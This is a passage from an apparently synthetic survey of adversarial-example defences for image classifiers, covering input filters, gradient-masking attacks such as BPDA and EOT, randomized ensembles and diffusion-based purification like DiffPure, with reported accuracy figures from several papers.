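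Filters are more likely to work against perturbations of this sort, as the random flips and crops in the earlier experiment by Crawford and colleagues suggest. Such perturbations are more common at smaller budgets. By the loosest of that paper's three thresholds, 64.3 per cent of successful PGD examples against an ordinary network at 1/255 were blind spots of that one network, compared with 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. This may be partly why JPEG helped at 1/255 but hardly at all at 5/255, although smaller perturbations are also easier to erase.

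*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later disputed how useful non-robust features are, examining whether networks can learn good general representations from them alone. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the 2023 paper concluded that these features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where a network learns from labelled examples. That would make them less fundamental than the 2019 paper implied, but filtering them out would still reduce clean accuracy, because the classifiers that filters protect usually learn from labels.

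*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-target experiment to five collections of small medical images and concludes that such features are widespread there too. *Natural Jammers* reports that non-robust features sometimes mislead ordinary networks on clean photographs. A filter that removed the features might improve accuracy on those photographs.

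## Whether a filter holds against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who knows the filter treats f∘g as a single classifier and usually follows the gradient of its loss. The chain rule gives that gradient as a product:

∇ₓL(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u)), with u = g(x).

The first factor contains J_g, the filter's Jacobian, which is a table of how fast each output value of the filter changes with each input value. The second factor is the classifier's gradient at the filtered image. For a blur or a learned denoiser, both factors are easy to compute, so an attacker can run ordinary PGD on the whole system. Other filters have a Jacobian that is zero, random or numerically useless. Athalye and colleagues described these three cases and gave attackers a method for attacking each.

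### Recovering the gradient

Rounding is the simplest example of a filter without a usable slope. Its output stays constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real filter to compute the classifier's answer, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in h to compute the gradient. If g(x) is close to x, the simplest stand-in is h(x) = x, and then

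∇ₓL(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u)) at u = g(x).

The attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's gradient there and applies the resulting step to the unfiltered image.

This works because a filter that stays close to its input has to pass on most changes to it. In the earlier example of rounding to eight levels, most colour values did not change and the rest jumped a whole level, but the average change for evenly spread values was still the attacker's 8 steps, as the stand-in predicts. More generally, if the filter never moves a value by more than r, the change in its output differs from the attacker's change by at most 2r. Designers who keep g(x) close to x therefore make BPDA more accurate.

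Each BPDA step uses a slightly inaccurate gradient, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The differentiable stand-in for the filter should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, because it was optimising against a different system from the one deployed.

Random filters need a different method. If the filter draws a transformation t at random for each image, the gradient for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss instead:

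∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)))] = E[∇ₓL(f(t(x)))] ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(tⱼ(x))),

where t₁ to tₘ are m independent draws. Each step costs m gradient computations, and the error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

The third problem arises when a filter runs a long optimisation loop on every image. Differentiating through the loop multiplies the slopes of all its steps, so the gradient can become too small or too large to use. A hundred steps with a slope of 0.9 give a product of about 0.00003, and a hundred with a slope of 1.1 give almost 14,000. The attacker can avoid the loop by changing variables, a method called reparameterisation. This requires a differentiable function h whose outputs the filter leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), and the attacker can ignore the filter and search for a z that makes h(z) both close to the original image and misclassified.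 The method suits purifiers such as Defense-GAN, in which a generative network can serve as h.

### Signs of gradient masking

An attack may fail because the system is robust or because the search has gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues list five results that point to a faulty search:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than one with full access to the model.
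- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these five signs should appear if the search works properly. For example, an attacker with full access can ignore the gradients, and one with a large budget doesn't have to use all of it. The denoisers that Boytsov and colleagues trained showed a version of the second sign, because perturbations computed without the denoiser were far more effective than those computed through it. But a defence can show none of the signs and still mask its gradients, and Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case.

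### The 2018 case study

They applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers reported robustness to attackers with full knowledge, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, within the limits set by the original papers.

Guo and colleagues' filters were among the six. EOT alone defeated random cropping, and BPDA with h(x) = x alone defeated JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Total variation minimisation and quilting required both. At the smallest perturbation budget in the original tests, accuracy with the strongest filters fell from over 60 per cent to 0, and the attacker could make the model output a chosen wrong label every time. This is strong evidence against the argument that quilting's discrete choices and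 the filters' randomness would stop informed attackers.

Another defence resized each image at random, from 299 pixels across to at most 330, and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, giving 12,528 possible versions of each image. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of versions, which left accuracy at 32.8 per cent. They dismissed an attack on many more versions as computationally impossible. EOT does not need to try every version, because a fresh sample at each step is enough to estimate the average over all of them. EOT reduced accuracy to 0 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

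Stochastic activation pruning adds randomness inside the network by setting some of each layer's activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scaling up the rest. Its designers had tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged ten gradients at each, and repaired a calculation that divided by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9 per cent at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0 at 0.031.

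Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The aim was to stop the network from responding almost linearly to small changes. Here g(x) does not even have the same format as x, so the attack needed a different stand-in. For level k of l, it used

h(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which rises smoothly once x passes the threshold k/l. The designers' own attack had left accuracy at 50 per cent at 0.031, and BPDA reduced it to 0.

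The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent accuracy against an attack with full access to the network. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy further, to 67 per cent, which was already a sign of masking. BPDA reduced it to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. Training had exposed the network only to the weaker attack, and it had not learned to resist a better one.

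The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and neither put a filter in front of the classifier.

### Defences that came with informed attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defences had been tested in some way against an attacker who knew how they worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

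Several of the thirteen defences filter the image or the activations. One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which activations are kept, so the loss stays level over a very short distance and then jumps. The gradient describes only the level part, so Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope from 20,000 small random changes to the image at each step of the attack. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the filter from 50.0 to 0.16 per cent at 8/255, which showed that the filter had removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

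Mixup inference blends the incoming image with other images at random and averages the predictions. Its designers tested it with an attack that averaged finished adversarial examples, none of which accounted for the blending. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over the blends instead, accuracy fell from 57 to 43.9 per cent. The underlying adversarially trained network scored 42.5 per cent without the filter, so the filter added little or nothing.

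A third defence, the robust sparse Fourier transform, keeps only an image's largest discrete cosine transform coefficients to resist attacks that alter a few pixels. A standard attack run through the filter needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

ME-Net is a partial exception. It discards random pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest and trains the network on the results. The original test used BPDA but did not average over the choice of pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues did both, accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 fell to 15 per cent, but it fell no further even when they removed the filter altogether. They concluded that the network itself, having been trained on filtered images, had become somewhat robust.

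Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the evidence for these techniques was inadequate, not that the techniques are worthless. They advise against turning their attacks into a standard test, because for any fixed attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Researchers had also run AutoAttack on four of the same defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partially where the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely.

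### One line of code

BPDA can hide a weakness when it is used wrongly. SABRE, a filter in front of an adversarially trained network, appeared at a major security conference in 2024. In its original evaluation, the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the filter was fully differentiable but that the evaluation code had wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced the correct gradient with a much worse one. When Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, robust accuracy fell to 0.

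The published results already showed clear signs of a problem. SABRE kept about 92 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every picture the same grey. On a speech task, accuracy was 83.6 per cent on clean recordings and 95.7 per cent under PGD. In their reply, SABRE's designers attributed the second result to the filter, which they said filters noisier inputs more strongly and also removes noise from clean ones. That might explain why a particular attack raised accuracy, but it does not support the claim of robustness. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under the best attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

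The designers then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini defeated each:

| Version | What spoiled the gradient | Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | an unnecessary BPDA wrapper | remove the wrapper | 0% |
| second | a rounding function whose slope had the wrong sign | add a BPDA wrapper | 0% |
| third | rounding to eight levels | ignore the rounding when computing gradients | 0% |
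| fourth | unknown | step in the opposite direction | 4% |

Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network for the second version because the designers had not released one. The designers replied that they had used BPDA only to make sure the code was differentiable, and that attacks built specifically for SABRE were outside the paper's scope. Inaccurate gradients also matter for larger filters. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu name them as one reason diffusion purifiers had seemed robust.

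### Why more randomness has not been enough

One response to EOT is to make the filter more random. BaRT, a defence from 2019, chooses among 25 kinds of transformation, each with random settings, and applies several in a row. Other researchers defeated it three years later with a complicated attack.

Gao and colleagues first asked how much the randomness in older defences had contributed. They repeated the earlier attacks without EOT, using one random draw per step, and adjusted the number and size of the steps:

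| Defence | Gradients computed with EOT | Success | Gradients computed without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filters of Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99% |
| random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

The filter draws new randomness at every step of PGD, so taking many small steps averages it out without EOT. EOT helped only when the filter was much noisier. Against strong Gaussian noise, with 1,000 gradient computations each, attacks aimed at a chosen label succeeded 40.3 per cent of the time with EOT and 34.8 per cent without it.

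A filter that random also confuses the classifier, so designers retrain the classifier on filtered images. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the protection. A classifier is invariant to a random filter t if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every draw of t.

Suppose a classifier f satisfies f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every transformation t that the defence might draw. The equation then also holds for attacked images, so f(t(x + δ)) = f(x + δ), and any perturbation δ that fools the classifier alone also fools the defended system on every draw. Real training gives only partial invariance, but in a one-number model the protection provably shrinks steadily as invariance grows.

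Their experiments with real networks showed the same pattern. In the retraining experiment described earlier, which used up to six of BaRT's transformations, clean accuracy recovered and attacks then succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise at levels of 0.3 and above, an attack aimed at a chosen label was almost impossible before retraining and much easier afterwards. They did not test BaRT with all its transformations, but it seems to have taken three years to defeat more because the attack was difficult than because the defence had any lasting robustness.

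Gao and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the argument. The filter could leave a classifier's output unchanged on clean images and still change it on attacked ones. One way to achieve this would be to make the classifier give the same output through every filter on clean images, while ensuring that no perturbation works through all of them.

### When a random choice helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when choosing at random between two classifiers improves robustness. Let η₁ and η₂ be the error rates of the two under the best attack on each. Let P be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier but no single perturbation fools both. A random choice beats the better classifier if and only if

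P > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best choice then gives both options equal probability, with an error rate of ½(η₁ + η₂ − P). If η₁ and η₂ are 50 and 60 per cent and P is 30 per cent, the random system errs 40 per cent of the time. They add that P is hard to make large in practice, because perturbations transfer easily between networks.

The same reasoning applies when a classifier sits behind a filter chosen at random from several. If there are four equally likely filters and an attacker can defeat each one separately, a perturbation aimed at one filter succeeds at least a quarter of the time. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 75 per cent, and it reaches that level only if no perturbation defeats more than one filter.

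### Filters trained to disagree

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, make the strongest current case for a filter of this kind. They train four small filters in front of an unchanged classifier, and the system picks one at random for each prediction. Each filter adds the output of two small convolutions to the image. They argue that earlier random filters failed because their gradients pointed in similar directions, so that one perturbation worked for all of them. They measure this agreement, for filters i and j with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, by the squared cosine of the angle between them:

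Γ = ( gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖) )².

Training penalises agreement between the filters' gradients and between the gradients of the class scores through each filter. It also rewards correct labels on clean images and on images attacked through the classifier alone. On a ResNet, the penalties raised accuracy under an informed attack at 4/255 from 3.7 per cent to 53.8 per cent.

The best-known figure, about 60 per cent, comes from an attack with BPDA and EOT. But the filters are differentiable, so BPDA is as unnecessary here as it was for SABRE. Attacks with the true gradients did better on all four ImageNet networks:

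| Network | Clean | PGD with BPDA and EOT | PGD with EOT only | AutoAttack with EOT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7% | 60.2% | 53.8% | 50.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0% | 53.7% | 50.4% | 49.7% |
| DeiT-S | 82.4% | 57.2% | 48.2% | 48.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 54.9% |

Even these figures are probably too high. The paper's standard setting for EOT is five random draws per step. For ViT-B/16, Guesmi and Shafique also report what happens with more:

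| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 4/255, accuracy was still falling at 20 draws. But there are only four filters, so an attacker can compute all four gradients and get the exact average with less computation than five random draws need. If the filters are equally likely, five draws include all four less than a quarter of the time.

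*DRIFT* passes some of the checks for gradient masking: larger budgets lower accuracy, and true gradients work better than approximate ones. The paper does not report an unlimited informed attack or a random search. It compares the computed gradients with measured changes in the loss along random directions and finds a typical mismatch of 0.005 to 0.008. The gradients had a median length of 1.67, which for a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a typical slope of only about 0.004 in a random direction. The mismatch is at least as large as the slope being checked, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the gradients are accurate.

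The theoretical argument also leaves out the most important attacker, who knows the defence and computes one perturbation for all four filters together. Its main theorem concerns a perturbation computed for one filter and then tried on the others. Because the penalty uses a squared cosine, it discourages opposite gradients as much as identical ones and pushes the filters' gradients towards right angles. If four gradients of equal length are at right angles to one another, a step along their sum still raises each filter's loss half as fast as a step designed for that filter alone. To a first approximation, the attacker therefore needs twice the ℓ2 budget to defeat all four. That would be a real but modest improvement for a classifier that fails at very small budgets.

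EOT may also be unreliable on filters like these, even with exact averages. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that an attack on the average loss can miss adversarial perturbations that exist. Suppose a defence picks at random between two classifiers, one that fails if the first of two pixels changes by 0.9 and one that fails if the second does, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. Following the average gradient changes each pixel by 0.71 and fools neither classifier. Changing a single pixel by 1 would fool one of them, and so succeed half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that, because of this flaw, training classifiers to have dissimilar gradients can make a system look more robust than it is.

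Their own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time. For each, it moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary and keeps the change if average accuracy does not rise. They tested it on three networks trained to have different weaknesses, each of which correctly labelled about 87 per cent of the images built to fool another. When one of the three was chosen at random, accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was 43.4 per cent under PGD on the average loss and 14.9 per cent under ARC. Perturbations that fooled several networks at once were common, although attacks on single networks had rarely found them.

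*DRIFT* gives similar evidence that its filters have different weaknesses. When Guesmi and Shafique computed perturbations for one filter and tried them on another, accuracy was between 42.5 and 77.3 per cent. They did not report each filter's accuracy against perturbations computed for that filter, so we cannot tell how much of the accuracy comes from disagreement between filters and how much from filters that are individually hard to attack.

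*DRIFT* appeared at ICLR in 2026, and no independent test of it seems to have been published. A decisive test would take little computation. It would use the exact average over the four filters, attack each filter separately, and run ARC with many steps and several starting points. If accuracy stayed near 50 per cent at 4/255, *DRIFT* would be good evidence that a filter can protect a classifier without changing it.

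## Whether generative models can restore the original image

A generative model has learned from many photographs which arrangements of pixels are likely, so it might be able to reconstruct the original image from an attacked one. Purification means passing every incoming image through such a model and classifying the result.

The argument for purification is that natural images lie in a thin region of pixel space, called the data manifold. A classifier trains only on images from this region, so its training does not determine how it should behave elsewhere. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 of 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation in a random direction would have about 0.3 per cent of its squared length along those dimensions, and the rest would lead off the manifold. If adversarial perturbations are similar, a model that moves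 the image to the nearest natural image will remove nearly all of the perturbation and keep the content. The purifier also learns only from clean images, so it could protect many classifiers without retraining them or assuming a particular type of attack.

The argument has two weak points. Attackers don't choose directions at random, so they may find a perturbation that stays on the manifold. The nearest natural picture may also belong to another class.

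### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend, from 2018, uses a model that predicts each colour value of an image from the values before it. To purify an image, it goes through the values in that order and replaces each with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the input value. PixelDefend reported 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, and described attacks through the purifier as impractical because the gradient would have to pass through thousands of steps. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass those steps when computing the gradient, and reduced accuracy to 9 per cent.

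Defense-GAN, from the same year, uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. It searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier, which therefore sees only pictures that the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits. They found that the generator could produce pictures that looked like the original digit but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect search would return these pictures unchanged, but the actual search was imperfect and altered them. Athalye and colleagues therefore needed another attack, with BPDA, which succeeded 45 per cent of the time. Some of the defence's robustness thus came from errors in its search.

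### How DiffPure works

Diffusion models produce much better pictures than these earlier generators. They learn to remove random noise from photographs at every noise level, and they generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a purifier called DiffPure that starts from the incoming image instead. It first adds noise up to a chosen time t*:

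x(t*) = √ᾱ · x_adv + √(1 − ᾱ) · z.

Here x_adv is the attacked image, z is random Gaussian noise, and ᾱ is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure usually goes a tenth of the way to pure noise. With the usual settings, ᾱ is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95 per cent of its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

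The purifier then works back to time 0. In the version with separate steps, each one computes

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − cₜ · n(xₜ, t)) / √αₜ + σₜ · zₜ.

The network n estimates the noise in the current image, and zₜ is a fresh random draw. The constants cₜ, αₜ and σₜ depend only on the step. DiffPure solves a continuous version of the same process and passes the final image to an ordinary classifier.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content that determines the label. When Nie and colleagues added more noise by raising t*, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* was 0.075 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.1 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 for an attack that shifts pixels slightly.

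They support the method with a theorem about the distributions of clean and attacked images. If pₜ and qₜ are these distributions after noise up to time t, then

∂/∂t KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ≤ 0,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Adding noise therefore brings the distributions closer together, and they describe the perturbation as "washed out". But the theorem doesn't say how much noise is enough. At t* = 0.1 the noise in a single pixel is about five times as large as a change of 8/255. It is independent in every pixel, however, whereas the attacker coordinates all 3,072 changes. Along the direction of the perturbation, the full change is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise. So the noise alone doesn't hide the perturbation, and the reverse process has to remove it.

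Another of their theorems limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · Cₛ.

γ grows with t*, C depends mainly on the number of colour values, and Cₛ limits the output of the denoising network. All the terms are positive, so the purified image may be farther from the clean one than the attacked image was. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone is more than seven times the largest possible ‖δ‖. The theorem is therefore compatible with restoration but gives no assurance of it.

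The first results were impressive, with DiffPure reaching 70.64 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.24 per cent for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. DiffPure also seemed to work against several types of attack. In another comparison, it scored 70.0 per cent under an ℓ∞ attack, 70.9 per cent under an ℓ2 attack and 55.0 per cent under the pixel-shifting attack. A network adversarially trained for the same ℓ∞ budget scored 49.0, 19.2 and 4.8 per cent.

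### Better gradients with the same knowledge

An attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through a long series of denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. Ordinary back-propagation stores every intermediate result and soon runs out of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving another equation from the output back to the input and stores almost nothing. They averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. Their attacker knew the classifier, the purifier and the probabilities of the random draws, so the test was adaptive in the usual sense. But errors in the numerical solver can make the adjoint gradient inaccurate.

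Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, gave the attacker the same knowledge and a better gradient. They computed it through a shortened purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, which left enough memory for ordinary back-propagation. They then tested the resulting images on the full purifier. They also tried PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step:

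| Gradient | Attack | DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| adjoint method | PGD | 74.38% |
| adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| shortened purifier | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| shortened purifier | PGD | 46.84% |

Some later papers attribute the last figure to full gradients, but it comes from the shortened purifier. BPDA, which had defeated PixelDefend, left DiffPure with 81.45 per cent accuracy, probably because a diffusion purifier changes the image too much for BPDA's simple stand-in to be accurate.

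Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a purifier that can steer the denoising so that the result resembles the incoming image. Accuracy under attack was 38.44 per cent without steering, 24.06 per cent with steering by pixel distance, and 6.88 per cent with steering by a measure of visual structure, although both kinds of steering raised accuracy on clean images. A purifier that stays closer to the incoming image probably also preserves more of the perturbation.

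Putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.03 to 58.24 per cent. Zhou and colleagues had already seen similar damage with simpler denoisers.

### An attacker who knows the random draws

In their original experiments, Nie and colleagues had noticed that randomness mattered a great deal. When they removed the fresh noise from the reverse process, robust accuracy fell from 70.64 to 39.86 per cent, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, isolated the effect by telling the attacker which random numbers the purifier would use:

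| Random draws known to the attacker | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| none | 47.27% |
| noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| noise in the reverse process | 35.25% |
| all | 16.80% |

These figures are for a purifier that follows DiffPure's procedure with a smaller network. DiffPure itself scored 55.96 per cent in the version of the test with unknown draws. The 16.80 per cent should therefore be compared with 47.27 per cent, not with the 70.64 per cent that DiffPure first reported.

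A real attacker could know the draws by learning the seed of the random number generator. Otherwise, Kerckhoffs' principle allows the draws to be secret, because the defender can replace them for every image. The figure of 16.80 per cent therefore measures how much the purifier protects the classifier when the purifier is a fixed function known to the attacker. It is not the purifier's robust accuracy against the usual adaptive attacker, who does not know the draws.

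Liu and colleagues also computed one perturbation for 128 known sets of draws, and it raised the loss much less than a perturbation for one known set. Part of the benefit of randomness may therefore be real, for the same reason that choosing randomly between two classifiers helps when no single perturbation fools both. But this comparison used only single-step perturbations, and a longer search might find one that works for more of the draws.

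They then trained the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations reshaped to look more like Gaussian noise. This raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93 to 55.76 per cent against 200 steps of PGD with 20 random draws per step. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew the random draws, so added randomness does not fully explain the improvement. However, the training needs a classifier to attack, which makes purification less independent of particular attacks.

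### How an attack steers the purifier

Supporters of purification assume that each denoising step moves the image towards natural pictures. That holds only if the denoising network estimates the noise correctly, and an attacker can mislead this network as well as the classifier. Kassis and colleagues argue that an ordinary gradient attack does so automatically. With a step size η, the attack lowers the average probability of the correct label y over N purified copies x̂₁ to x̂_N:

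x ← x − η · (1/N) Σₙ ∇ₓ M_y(x̂ₙ),

where M_y is the classifier's probability for y. By the chain rule, each gradient passes back through all the denoising steps. It therefore measures how a change in the image would alter the noise estimates and the picture that results from them. The attack favours changes that make the purifier itself produce an image the classifier gets wrong.

In the theorem for this claim, the purifier's parameters depend on the image. The stored weights don't change, so the theorem describes what the attack optimises. It doesn't prove that the optimisation succeeds, which experiments have to test.

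Earlier experiments had used faulty gradients. Besides the inaccuracy of the adjoint method, Kassis and colleagues found these problems:

- Several attacks averaged too few purifications, so their gradients were noisy.
- Because of rounding in a common software library, some programs may have run the denoising network at slightly different times for the gradient than for the purification.
- Programs ignored part of the gradient when a purifier used the incoming image to guide the denoising.
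- The code for DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, contained a faulty version of Lee and Kim's shortened purifier.

They released a toolkit, DiffBreak, that corrects these errors. The missing guidance gradients mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which generates a picture from pure noise and uses the incoming image only for guidance. Its designers had reported 92.67 per cent accuracy, but with the corrected gradient it was 25.78 per cent, even when the defender took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

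### Ten attempts and a majority vote

Most earlier tests purified each finished adversarial image once. DiffHammer's designers instead purified it ten times at each step of the attack and counted the attack as successful if any copy fooled the classifier. They had in mind an attacker who can resubmit a picture, for example at a login that locks after ten failures. Kassis and colleagues applied the same rule with corrected gradients, and also counted how often a majority of the ten copies received the right label. The figures are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

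| Attack | All ten copies correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |

DiffAttack adds a term to the loss at each denoising step, and DiffHammer concentrates on the purification paths that seem most vulnerable. Under the majority vote, neither did meaningfully better than AutoAttack. DiffHammer's advantage of 1.17 points is three images out of 256, and it did worse than AutoAttack against GDMP. Accurate gradients seem to matter more than tailoring the attack to the diffusion process.

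The column for ten correct copies cannot be compared with results for a single purification, because requiring all ten to be correct lowers accuracy even for a good random defence. If each purification had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, a single attempt would give 90 per cent accuracy, but all ten would be correct only 35 per cent of the time. The 17.19 per cent figure is the accuracy against an attacker who can keep trying. A defender who can run ten purifications per image would do better to take the vote.

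Stopping an attack at its first success can also make it look stronger than it is. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that the success may come from one lucky draw. They save each finished adversarial image, purify it again up to 50 times and average the classifier's outputs. In this test, DiffPure's accuracy on DiffAttack images was 61.57 per cent, compared with 46.88 per cent in the original DiffAttack paper.

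Their own attack uses exact gradients through the full purifier. It stores the image after each denoising step, then reruns the steps one at a time to compute the gradient, which needs far less memory but about twice the time. With 100 steps of PGD and 20 draws per step, DiffPure kept 43.53 per cent accuracy when they purified each finished adversarial image once, and 41.76 per cent when they averaged 50 purifications.

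Three groups using different gradient calculations have therefore found accuracy of about 40 to 47 per cent against an attacker who doesn't know the random draws and whose repeated attempts aren't counted. That is a real improvement on an undefended classifier, but in Lee and Kim's comparison, an adversarially trained network of the same design as DiffPure's classifier kept 63.38 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack.

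DiffPure's result for small ℓ2 perturbations has held up better. At a budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58 per cent accuracy, while Du and colleagues measured 70.00 per cent with one purification and 77.65 per cent with 50. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 40.93 to 22 per cent with one classifier and from 44.39 to 34 per cent with another, but they tested only 100 images.

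In another experiment, researchers trained diffusion purifiers for CIFAR-10 on different datasets. A purifier trained on CIFAR-10 kept 35.48 per cent accuracy under attack, and one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures kept 37.89 per cent. One trained on photographs of food kept only 7.65 per cent. These purifiers use randomness in the same way, so the difference suggests that what a purifier learns about natural images contributes to robustness.

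### Low-frequency changes

The majority vote restored some accuracy because many perturbations fool the classifier on only some of the purified copies. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that random noise easily masks changes that vary from pixel to pixel, so they built an attack out of smoother ones. It adds a perturbation δ and passes the image through a chain of learned smoothing filters F, whose weights differ from pixel to pixel. The attack minimises

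ℓ(F(x + δ)) + c · max( LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0 ),

where ℓ is low when the defended classifier gives a wrong label. LPIPS is a measure of how different two pictures look, computed from the features of a neural network, and the constant c sets the penalty for exceeding 0.05.

Against this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 3.13 per cent, even with a vote over 128 purified copies of each image. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight copies, its accuracy was zero. Using an adversarially trained classifier after the purifier did no better, with 0.78 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

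The attack limits how different the picture looks rather than how far each colour value moves, so these results don't lower the purifier's robust accuracy at 8/255. But they weaken the claim that purification works against unfamiliar attacks, which was one of the main reasons to prefer it to adversarial training. Sharma and colleagues had found the same weakness in simpler filters.

### Where the protection comes from

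If a purifier restores the original image, its output should be closer to that image than its input was. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that the output was farther away. On CIFAR-10, PGD images at 8/255 were at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the clean originals before purification and 3.64 after it. The largest change to any colour value rose from 0.031 to 0.316.

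Pixel distance can be misleading, since shifting a picture by one pixel changes many values but hardly alters its appearance. But structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, also fell, from 0.965 to 0.796. Purification increased the distance in every variant tested, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and also for images with uniform random noise instead of adversarial perturbations.

Most of the movement comes from the purifier's own randomness. When Liu and Wei purified one image repeatedly, the results scattered widely. They then kept the random draws fixed and purified many slightly different versions of the image. Before purification, these versions were at an average distance of 1.004 from their centre, and afterwards the distance was only 0.241. The purifier had moved the whole group to a new place and made it smaller. They call this effect compression, and measure it for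 a perturbation δ by

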